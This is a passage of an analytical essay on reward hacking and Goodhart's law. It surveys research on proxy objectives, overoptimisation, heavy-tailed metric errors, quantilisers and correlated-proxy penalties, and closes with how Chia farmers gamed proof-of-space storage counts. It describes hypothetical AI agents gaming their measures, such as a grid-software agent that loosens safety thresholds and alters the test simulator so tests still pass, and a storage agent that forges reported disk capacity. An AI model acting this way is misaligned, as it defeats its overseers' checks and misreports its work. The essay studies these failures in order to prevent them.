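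The model is also relevant to Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, in which people adjust the reward as they see its results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off at once. Replacing the proxy works better if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly relative to the person's reactions. The person can then reward whichever attributes matter most at the moment and be sure of some improvement. On the website, that means rewarding revenue and quality at the start and stopping midway, where all four attributes matter equally. The agent must also leave the person free to change the proxy, a condition Byrnes expects a powerful agent to break.

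Resource metrics have a further problem because storage and money are mostly means to other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay in an intermediate state or go on to a final goal that gives a large reward M, after which it spends a long time back in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 for each step in the intermediate state. Suppose M is 100 and the agent needs 1,000 steps to return. Pursuing the final goal then earns about 0.1 per step, while waiting earns 5, so the agent waits forever. Similarly, if a laboratory gave an agent a large reward for finished experiments and a small daily reward for storage held, the agent might never run the experiment the storage was for.

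### Effort goes where the score is

Economists have studied a version of this problem in employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

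In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others. Under some conditions, the best contract contains no incentive pay at all, even when part of the work is easy to measure. For example, an owner who hires a builder to renovate a house can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for speed draws all of the builder's attention to speed. Under a fixed wage, the builder is still willing to do some work and to divide it as the owner prefers.

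A fixed wage corresponds to Skalse and colleagues' constant reward, which is unhackable because it rates all behavior equally. A fixed wage can work for builders, who already have some willingness to work, but an agent trained from scratch on a constant reward learns nothing.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the economists' model to AI. The agent's work has several qualities, and the evaluator measures only some of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, and more effort on a quality improves it with diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1, the alignment gap, describes how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's actual goal. The agent acts as if each quality had the following weight:

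measured quality: λ × evaluator's weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × true weight

Suppose an agent divides its effort between two qualities, such as how much storage it adds and how well it keeps the data safe. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the effort budget is 1, and all the weights are 1. The true value is the sum of the two qualities. An equal split of effort is best, and gives √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.414.

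Now suppose the evaluator measures only storage and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are 1 for storage and 0.5 for safety, so the agent maximises √e₁ + 0.5√e₂ with e₁ + e₂ = 1. At the best split, moving a little effort from one quality to the other gains nothing. This happens when √e₂ is half of √e₁, so the agent puts a quarter as much effort into safety as into storage.

| Alignment gap λ | Effort on storage | Effort on safety | Measured quality | True value |
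|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.894 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.095 |

With λ at 0.5, the measured quality is 26% higher than under the ideal split, and the true value is 5% lower. Wang and Huang prove that some true value is lost whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluator misses at least one quality. As in the example, the proof works because unmeasured qualities keep only the fraction 1 − λ of their true weight and measured ones keep more, so effort shifts toward the measured ones.

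Some critics might reply that a single overall score can reflect every quality at once. Wang and Huang answer that one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is, but their own model doesn't support this. If the score in the example were storage plus safety, it would be one number and the agent would still split its effort equally. The loss comes from leaving a quality out of the score, which need not happen when several qualities are combined into one number. The result still applies to a count of terabytes, because that count leaves out safety.

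The model also extends to agents that gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so do some pairs of tools, since an agent can use each tool correctly but combine them badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 10 + 45 = 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator that checks five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. If a self-improving agent writes its own tools, the number of qualities checked would need to grow much faster than the number of tools to maintain coverage.

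Wang and Huang's equations don't support their conclusion that hacking gets worse without bound as coverage falls. If there are 100 equally important qualities, the evaluator measures only one, and everything else is as in the example, the loss is only about half a percent, because the other 99 qualities still have equal weights. The loss becomes serious when the evaluator puts great weight on the one quality it measures. If that weight is 100, equal to the true weight of all the qualities together, the true value falls from a possible 10 to about 2. A laboratory that makes disk space the whole score is in roughly this position.

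The model assumes that effort follows the score, so it doesn't apply to an agent that ignores its evaluator. This is a mild assumption for trained systems, since training that didn't affect behaviour would be pointless. The fixed budget is a more serious limitation. An agent with four times the budget and λ at 0.5 reaches a true value of 2.683, far more than the original agent could achieve with a perfect split. In this model, growing ability can therefore more than make up for gaming, although Wang and Huang conjecture that this may stop once an agent can degrade its evaluator.

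### How much must a safe objective specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that depend only on outcomes, including any count of storage, followers or money. In the paper's setup, the designer fixes the objective in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how the world works and maximises that objective.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which does reduce outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue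 that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Their main theorem puts a minimum on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The minimum depends on three numbers:

- The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.
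- The baseline b describes what happens when a capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. It is the average true reward in that case plus half a standard deviation.
- The safety threshold V is the lowest average true reward that the designer will accept. It lies between b and the value of letting an untrained, essentially random system act.

The required information is at least

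(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

With p at one in a million, V at 0.5 and b at 0.01, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33. The objective must therefore carry at least 2.3 million bits.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The problem is like recommending a restaurant to a friend who will end up in one of a million towns, when only one restaurant in a hundred is good. Naming a good one in a single town takes a few bits. Because you don't know which town it will be, you have to name one for each of the million, and knowing one town's restaurants doesn't help with the next. In the simplest version of the proof, the outcomes fall into 1/p groups, only one of which is attainable, and the agent takes the outcome that the objective ranks highest in that group.

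A resource count contains very little information. The laboratory's storage script might take 100 characters, or 800 bits, nearly 3,000 times too few. "The number of followers of this account" is shorter still. Such metrics appeal partly because they are short enough for anyone to understand and check, but under this theorem's assumptions their brevity rules them out as fixed objectives for a sufficiently capable agent. Weak agents that behave randomly or simply are safe in this model, and Marklund and colleagues also prove that an imperfect objective can be useful if something limits the agent's optimisation enough.

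For other kinds of objective, 2.3 million bits is not much. It is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, and developers routinely train reward models on larger sets of human judgements. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If p were one in a hundred, the minimum would be 233 bits, and the theorem would no longer rule out even the storage script.

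The most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns people like one outcome learns nothing about any other. Human preferences for different outcomes are related. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday, and a short rule such as "don't cause blackouts" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues partly answer this with a second theorem, which groups similar outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a cell. They argue that grouping outcomes may not help much. If similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together, reaching a cell is no easier than reaching a single outcome, and the minimum is still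 2.3 million bits.

Under the opposite assumption, where a cell holds 1,000 outcomes and each has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance of reaching the cell is about one in a thousand, and the minimum drops to about 2,300 bits. That is still more than the storage script contains, but a page of text could hold it. The truth is probably between these cases. Neither theorem covers preferences that follow general rules across cells, a case Marklund and colleagues leave to future work.

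## How hard can an imperfect metric be pushed, and does it help that it has no ceiling?

The information bound applies to an agent that maximises its objective completely. Training usually stops well short of that, and an imperfect metric can be useful in the meantime. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, the website served its users best halfway through optimisation. How long a metric stays useful depends on how hard the agent optimises it and how large the metric's errors can get.

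### Why performance rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI study, made the classic measurements of how far a learned reward can be optimised before it stops being a reliable guide to quality. Paying people to grade every answer was too expensive, so the researchers replaced human judgement with a large reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer). They trained smaller reward models on its predictions, optimised language models against the smaller reward models, and graded the results with the large one.

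They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the researchers used KL divergence to measure how far the new policy had moved from the original. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely it is than the old policy to give each one. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 1.2 at n = 8 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score R followed these curves:

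best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (values chosen for illustration), the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 148 samples. It falls back to its starting value at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons made the fall gentler. The score of a language model five times as large peaked at almost the same distance, so greater ability didn't make the fall start sooner. The researchers estimated that retraining the reward model k times along the way would add βd ln k to the final reinforcement-learning score.

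Regressional noise can't explain the fall, because normally distributed noise slows the true score's rise but never reverses it. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which answers drift away from the kind the reward model was trained on.

Those experiments used GPT-3-era models. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a current system: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. It uses mathematics, published cases and an exact toy example, but reports no new language-model experiments.

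In the toy example, a model can produce five outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. A flawed evaluator scores them 0, 0.45, 0.8, 0.92 and 1, so it gives top marks to the rarest output, which is nearly worthless. These numbers determine what best-of-n sampling will do:

| Samples n | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
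| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

Eight samples more than double the true value. With 100, the chosen output is worse on average than one picked without any selection.

The rise isn't guaranteed either. Wahi's second evaluator overrates the most common output, which is worthless. With that evaluator, taking the better of just two samples cuts the true value from 0.309 to 0.179. Wahi also models prompt rewriting as a more restricted adjustment. It ended at 0.603 with the first evaluator, because it couldn't concentrate on the rare bad output, but fell to 0.042 with the second. Restricting how far a system can move from its starting point therefore protects it only from errors far from that point.

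In Wahi's example from a production system, performance didn't fall. One change to a prompt raised the share of answers whose reasoning satisfied an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. This is a single case, but it shows why a laboratory can't rely on a drop in performance to reveal gaming.

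### Where the path turns

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues measured how common the pattern is in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and later dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. This figure counts even tiny drops and depends on how they drew the rewards, so a laboratory can't use it to estimate how likely its own metric is to fail.

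To explain this, they again plot each policy by its visit counts, so each reward increases in a fixed direction. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that starts inside moves straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise. When the optimiser hits a face, it must turn and slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

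Suppose a storage agent has nine hours a day. Buying a drive takes two hours and making a backup takes one. The laboratory values each at 1, but the metric counts only drives. The agent starts with one purchase and three backups a day, which take five hours and have a total value of 4. It uses its spare time to make two more purchases, raising the value to 6. Now the day is full, and each further purchase means making two fewer backups. A fourth purchase leaves time for only one backup, so the metric rises again but the value drops to 5.

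Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The designer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true one. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the storage example, the true angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The gain per unit of distance is 1 while the agent has spare time and 0.45 once its day is full, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak.

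In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall. The designer also has to know θ. If the estimate is too small, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

### Choosing the best of n

The shape of a metric's error distribution matters as much as the errors' typical size. Suppose again that the true storage of the laboratory's candidate agents is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 TB and a standard deviation of 1 TB. Each reading is the true storage plus an independent error, and the laboratory keeps the agent with the highest of n readings.

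Suppose a metric's error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 TB, and its distribution is either normal or heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under the normal curve. The heavy-tailed distribution here has density (2/π)/(1 + x²)² at x, which is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It produces an error above 10 TB about once in 5,000 readings, while the normal distribution essentially never does.

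The table gives the winner's average lead over 5 TB, in the reading and in real storage.

| Candidates n | Normal error: lead in reading | Normal error: real lead | Heavy-tailed error: lead in reading | Heavy-tailed error: real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 TB | 1.09 TB (50%) | 2.14 TB | 1.13 TB (53%) |
| 1,000 | 4.58 TB | 2.29 TB (50%) | 8.3 TB | 0.66 TB (8%) |
| 100,000 | 6.20 TB | 3.10 TB (50%) | 37.5 TB | 0.13 TB (0.3%) |

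With ten candidates, the two kinds of error are almost impossible to tell apart. With 100,000 candidates and heavy-tailed error, the winner reports about 42.5 TB but has only about 5.13 TB, barely more than an agent picked at random. A laboratory that tested its metric on ten agents would have no warning that the metric fails this way at larger scale.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high reading. Under the normal curve, the logarithm of a value's improbability grows roughly with the square of its size, so a 3.1 TB error and a 3.1 TB lead in real storage are far more likely to occur together than a 6.2 TB lead from either one alone. The winner's lead is therefore part luck and part real storage. When errors have a heavy tail, one enormous error is much more likely than a moderate error combined with unusually large storage, so the winner is the agent with the enormous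 error, and its true storage is ordinary.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, increasingly strict selection eventually brings the goal's average back to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the goal's average without limit.

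They also show that a common safeguard fails when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep a trained model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the original model has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of producing an output with a reward above a million. The trained model could produce such outputs once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than about 0.02.

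Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts from a language model, and searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous case. A policy that used their best string 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

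### When the error depends on the goal

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall that OpenAI measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the goal is normally distributed, and the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the goal. The error is large for ordinary candidates and absent for very good or very bad ones. Strict selection then picks ordinary candidates with large errors in their favor, and the goal again returns to its average.

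El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation of the metric is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign effect. As the threshold on the metric rises, the metric becomes a poor guide to which of the passing candidates is best, but the goal keeps rising. The normal columns in the table are an example.

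Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, and all are normal, the real share of a large lead is

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b and c = 0, the share is the familiar half. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so every extra terabyte in the reading comes with a quarter of a terabyte less storage. This could happen if agents that spend their time forging readings have less time to buy drives. Light tails therefore don't protect the goal when gaming takes effort away from it.

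In their heavy-tailed example, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and large errors are most likely when the goal is small. As selection gets stricter, the goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a huge error is then a stronger sign that the goal is tiny. The thickness of the tail alone therefore doesn't determine how much damage selection does.

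### Follower counts and wealth

El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that heavy-tailed distributions are common in networks and economics. Follower counts and wealth are standard examples, since a few accounts and fortunes are enormously larger than the rest. A heavy tail doesn't by itself make a metric bad. When the goal and an independent error both follow power laws (the chance of exceeding x shrinks like a power of x), the correlation between metric and goal among the top candidates approaches 1 if the goal has the thicker tail, but becomes negative if the error does.

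How much error a bank balance contains depends on what the company wants. If it only wants money and the balance is accurate, there is no error, and the richest agent is the right one to keep. If it wants trading skill, luck is part of the error. Skill probably varies much less than fortunes do, so the extreme fortunes must owe a lot to luck or to large bets. Keeping the richest of 100,000 trading agents could then give a result like the bottom row of the table.

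Follower counts have the same problem when used to measure influence. Most accounts may have few fake followers, but anyone can buy them in bulk, so the error can be enormous for a few accounts. Disk space has this problem too. Real drives come in ordinary sizes and honest counting errors are small, but a forger can report any capacity, and one forger among 100,000 agents is enough to win. These are inferences from the theorems, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang didn't measure the errors in any real count.

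El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system in which the user's stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the designers underestimate the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available setting had a true score of 56,539. They warn that this simple model isn't compelling evidence about real platforms, but it suggests how a feedback loop can create extreme errors even when the average correlation is high.

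### What a missing ceiling does

A metric with no maximum can keep guiding learning, but its error has no maximum either. The tail results show that a single error can then outweigh every real difference between the agents.

A ceiling can therefore help. Suppose the laboratory treats every reading above 8 TB as exactly 8 TB and breaks ties at random. In the heavy-tailed case with 100,000 candidates, about 1,570 reach the ceiling. Picking one of them at random gives an average real lead of 1.33 TB, ten times the 0.13 TB from picking the agent with the highest reading. Wahi gives a related bound. If errors always lie within a range of width M, optimisation can widen the average gap between score and true value by at most M√(KL/2). If the error has no limit, M is infinite and the bound no longer restricts the gap.

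Ceilings also have drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that trades shares and receives its profit as a reward. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a limit on the reward would prevent extreme values from dominating. But it would also give the agent no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A ceiling is safer where extreme values are mostly errors than where they are real gains and losses.

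In practice every counter has a limit, and exceeding it can make the score wrong. In the 1990s the software researcher Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to write programs that control the braking of landing aircraft. The score penalised strong forces on the aircraft. Some programs earned excellent scores for landings that would have killed the pilot, because the force was so large that the number overflowed the memory set aside for it and the simulator recorded zero.

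A storage metric can fail in the same way. Suppose the laboratory's script subtracts used space from capacity to get free space, using unsigned 64-bit whole numbers, which can't be negative. If an agent makes the used space appear one byte larger than the capacity, the result wraps around to the largest number the format can hold, about 18 million TB.

An objective with no upper limit also has a mathematical problem. Suppose a plan has a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 TB, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4 TB, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8 TB, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 TB to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A second plan that yields twice as much in every case is better, but its expected value is also infinite, so an agent that compares expected values can't prefer it. If plans can also bring unlimited losses, the expected value may be undefined.

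Rewarding the logarithm of storage would fix this plan, but not one that yields 2 to the power 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward with upper and lower limits avoids the problem for every such plan. Peter de Blanc proved a much more general result in 2009. Under certain assumptions, if an agent assigns nonzero probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment and its utility has no bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

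No laboratory will build an agent that considers every computable hypothesis, and physics limits how much storage anyone can own, so the practical danger is milder. An agent with an unlimited objective may still base its plans mainly on remote chances of enormous gains, and its estimates of those chances are probably its least reliable.

### Pushing less hard

The ceiling of 8 TB turned the laboratory's choice into a random draw from the best-scoring 1.6% of agents. Researchers call a selector that works this way a quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution of options that the designer trusts, such as the actions people usually take, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the probability of each option above the cut-off as its base probability divided by q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as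 likely as it was in the base distribution. If a draw from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of being catastrophic, a draw from a quantiliser with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The storage example shows what this caution costs. The table gives the average real lead of the chosen agent:

| Choose from | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 TB | 1.28 TB |
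| Top 1% | 1.88 TB | 1.22 TB |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 TB | 0.53 TB |
| Single best of 100,000 | 3.10 TB | 0.13 TB |

With q = 1%, the laboratory gives up 1.22 TB if the error is normal and gains 1.09 TB if it is heavy-tailed. It has to choose q without knowing which kind of error it faces.

*Embedded Agency* compares a quantiliser to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. Self-improvement makes this question harder. If each generation of an agent draws from the top 1% of variations on the last, the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe rises by a factor of 100 each time, so after three generations a catastrophe that started at one in a million could be certain.

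*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, argues that optimising less strongly is probably not worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's useful planning along with its harmful planning. The plan is more positive about short-sighted training, in which the agent never learns from outcomes beyond a limited time. This removes the incentive for elaborate schemes whose benefits come late. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found less severe drops in short-sighted agents. But an agent trained this way might never learn to make the slow investments that gathering resources requires.

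Another approach is to penalise an agent for leaving familiar territory. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. They subtract a penalty from the proxy reward:

σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. χ² is the sum, over all combinations of situation and action, of the squared change in each combination's frequency divided by its frequency under the reference policy. The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens.

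Dividing by the old frequency makes the penalty for rare exploits very large. The policy that raised a one in 10¹⁸ event to one in 100,000 had a KL divergence of 0.0003, but its χ² divergence is about 100 million. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. It achieved a higher true reward than the current standard, penalties based only on the agent's choice of actions.

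Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this work. They train the agent against the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. If both rewards are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the new policy raises the proxy by P, the true reward changes by at least

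rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

With r = 0.8, P = 0.5 and χ² = 0.25, the agent is guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.4. If it changes its behaviour more to reach the same proxy score, so that χ² = 1, the minimum falls to −0.12 and improvement is no longer guaranteed.

In five test environments, this method achieved a competitive true reward and better worst-case results than its predecessor. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's policies sometimes entered situations the reference policy never visited, because the network that estimates the penalty hadn't trained for long enough. Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose r, and the values they chose in their experiments ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. The guarantee also excludes anything the reference policy never does. This is a serious drawback for a self-improving agent, since people want it to discover things that nobody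 has tried.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. An agent then maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from a random choice among those policies

where λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits of information the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The only extra condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they really do. A slight hint about which is better is then worth following gently, even if following it to the limit would be disastrous.

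The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so it may not apply to disk space or any other metric a laboratory chooses. It also gives no way to find the right λ, and the improvement may be tiny. For a self-improving agent, λ would also have to stay in the right range, but an agent that improves its own search optimizes the same metric harder unless something outside the agent limits it.

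## What happened when storage, followers and output counts were made targets?

Since 2021 the cryptocurrency Chia has paid people for the amount of disk space they hold, which is very close to the laboratory's metric. Advertisers have paid for follower counts for longer, and in 2025 a software firm told its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. In each case people had a strong reason to raise the number, and researchers or the operators recorded much of what those people did.

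### How to prove that a disk is full

Editing the file system worked for the forger because the laboratory's script read the capacity from the agent's own machine. A proof of space is a cryptographic protocol in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that it has set aside a large amount of storage. The verifier doesn't have to trust the capacity that the prover's machine reports, and it needs very little storage or computing power of its own.

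*A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) describes a proof of space with two phases. In the first, which can take a long time, the verifier sends a short random number. The prover runs a prescribed calculation on it and stores the result, a very long string of bits. The prover also computes a short fingerprint of the string, which later lets it show that any given piece belongs there. In the second phase, the verifier picks random positions in the string, and the prover has to return their contents quickly. A prover that has thrown away a tenth of the string will answer one question correctly 90% of the time, but its chance of answering 100 correctly is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

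The scheme works only if the prover has to answer within a time limit. The short random number is enough to rebuild the whole string, so a prover with unlimited time could store just that number and redo the calculation for each question. The scheme therefore needs a string that a computer can produce slowly from a short description but can't produce quickly from any description much shorter than the string itself. A prover who finds a faster way to rebuild the string can store less and still answer correctly, so passing the test shows that the prover has either the disk space or fast enough computation, but not which.

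Cryptographers have known for decades how well computation can replace memory. Suppose the prover has to find which of N inputs to a function produced a given output. If every input has a different output, the prover doesn't have to store all N answers. It can use a method that Martin Hellman published in 1980, which needs only S stored entries and T steps of computation, where S × T is about N. If N is a trillion, the prover can store a million entries instead of a trillion and find the answer in about a million steps, which take a modern processor a fraction of a second.

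*Beyond Hellman's time-memory trade-offs with applications to proofs of space* (Abusalah, Alwen and colleagues, 2017) presents functions that resist this. For the simplest one, anyone who can invert a sizeable share of the outputs must have storage squared times computation time (S² × T) of at least roughly N². With a table of a trillion entries, someone who stored only a million would need about a trillion steps, as much work as rebuilding the entire table. The bound rules out enormous savings but gives much weaker protection against modest ones. By the same formula, halving the storage requires only about four times the computation. Bram Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, also cofounded Chia, where modest savings caused trouble.

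### Smaller plots, same reward

Chia's participants, called farmers, fill their disks with files called plots. A standard plot takes up 101.4 GiB, or about 109 gigabytes (Djerrab, Gritti and Benzenati, 2026, *Green by Design?*). The network issues a challenge several times a minute, each farmer's software searches the plots for a valid proof, and the winner adds a block to the chain and earns coins. A farmer with twice as many plots wins twice as often, so rewards are proportional to the number of plots, and nobody has to inspect a disk.

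Chia Network's *Community Call* (2026) describes the whole point of the design as stopping people from using extra computing power to claim space they don't have. Farmers had found ways to do this by storing a smaller plot and using a processor to reconstruct the missing parts at each challenge. Chia Network's *Version 2.0.0 Release* (2023) added this compression to the company's own software in August 2023, and one of the middle settings shrinks a plot to 81.3 GiB. In February 2024 an independent developer, Nicolas Halper, released DrPlotter, a program that brought plots below 25 GiB.

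At that size a 1 TB drive earns as much as 4 TB of ordinary plots. If two farmers own 100 TB each and only one of them compresses, that farmer collects 80% of the rewards. This gives the other a strong reason to compress too. Once both do, they are back at 50% each, but both are running graphics processors around the clock. The reading now differs from the total, and Chia Network's *Releases* describes a screen in the software that shows "raw and effective space" separately.

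Halper later joined the company to design a replacement. In Chia Network's *Approaching the Next Generation of Proof of Space*, he explained the problem and put DrPlotter's saving at over 75%. In the 2026 call, which he also joined, the figure for the same generation of tools was about 50%. Even a 50% saving means that the measured storage was twice the actual total.

The network had also promised low energy use, and compression worked against that. Djerrab and colleagues estimate Chia's emissions at 0.88 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, 18 times what the company claimed. But this estimate also includes making the plots and manufacturing the hardware, and it rests on assumptions about what hardware different farmers use. In their own test on a farm of only 20 plots, compression made no noticeable difference to electricity use. The 18-fold figure therefore doesn't show how much compression added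 to emissions. Halper agrees, though, that farming with graphics processors took much more energy than the designers intended.

### Claiming space with no disk at all

An attacker can also avoid storing plots by grinding, which means building a plot when the challenge arrives, answering with it and then deleting it. Building a plot used to take too long for this to work. Djerrab and colleagues needed more than six hours to make one plot with the standard software, but about seven minutes with a faster program running on a graphics processor. According to Halper, a cluster of eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, can do the necessary part in under a second, and farmers have about 30 seconds to respond.

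To reduce the load on farmers' disks, Chia lets only one plot in 256 compete at each challenge. A 1 PiB farm holds about 10,000 standard plots, so about 40 are eligible each time. An attacker can choose plots that will be eligible and build only those. If the attacker produces 40 in time, they appear to own 10,000, which agrees with Halper's estimate that one cluster could fake almost 1 PiB.

Such a cluster cost over $300,000, far more than the disks it would replace, but an attacker can rent processors by the hour. Halper calculated that fewer than 30,000 clusters could win most of the blocks, and that renting them at $30 an hour each would cost under $1 million an hour. He considered the attack infeasible at the time because nobody could have found that many processors to rent, but he expected the supply to keep growing with the AI industry.

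In June 2024 Chia doubled the share of plots that compete at each challenge, so a grinder would have to build twice as many. *Chia Forks*, a guide from the farming pool SpaceFarmers, warned that the change would also double the proof-finding work for ordinary participants with compressed plots, and suggested that those who couldn't keep up might buy more processors or remove some disks.

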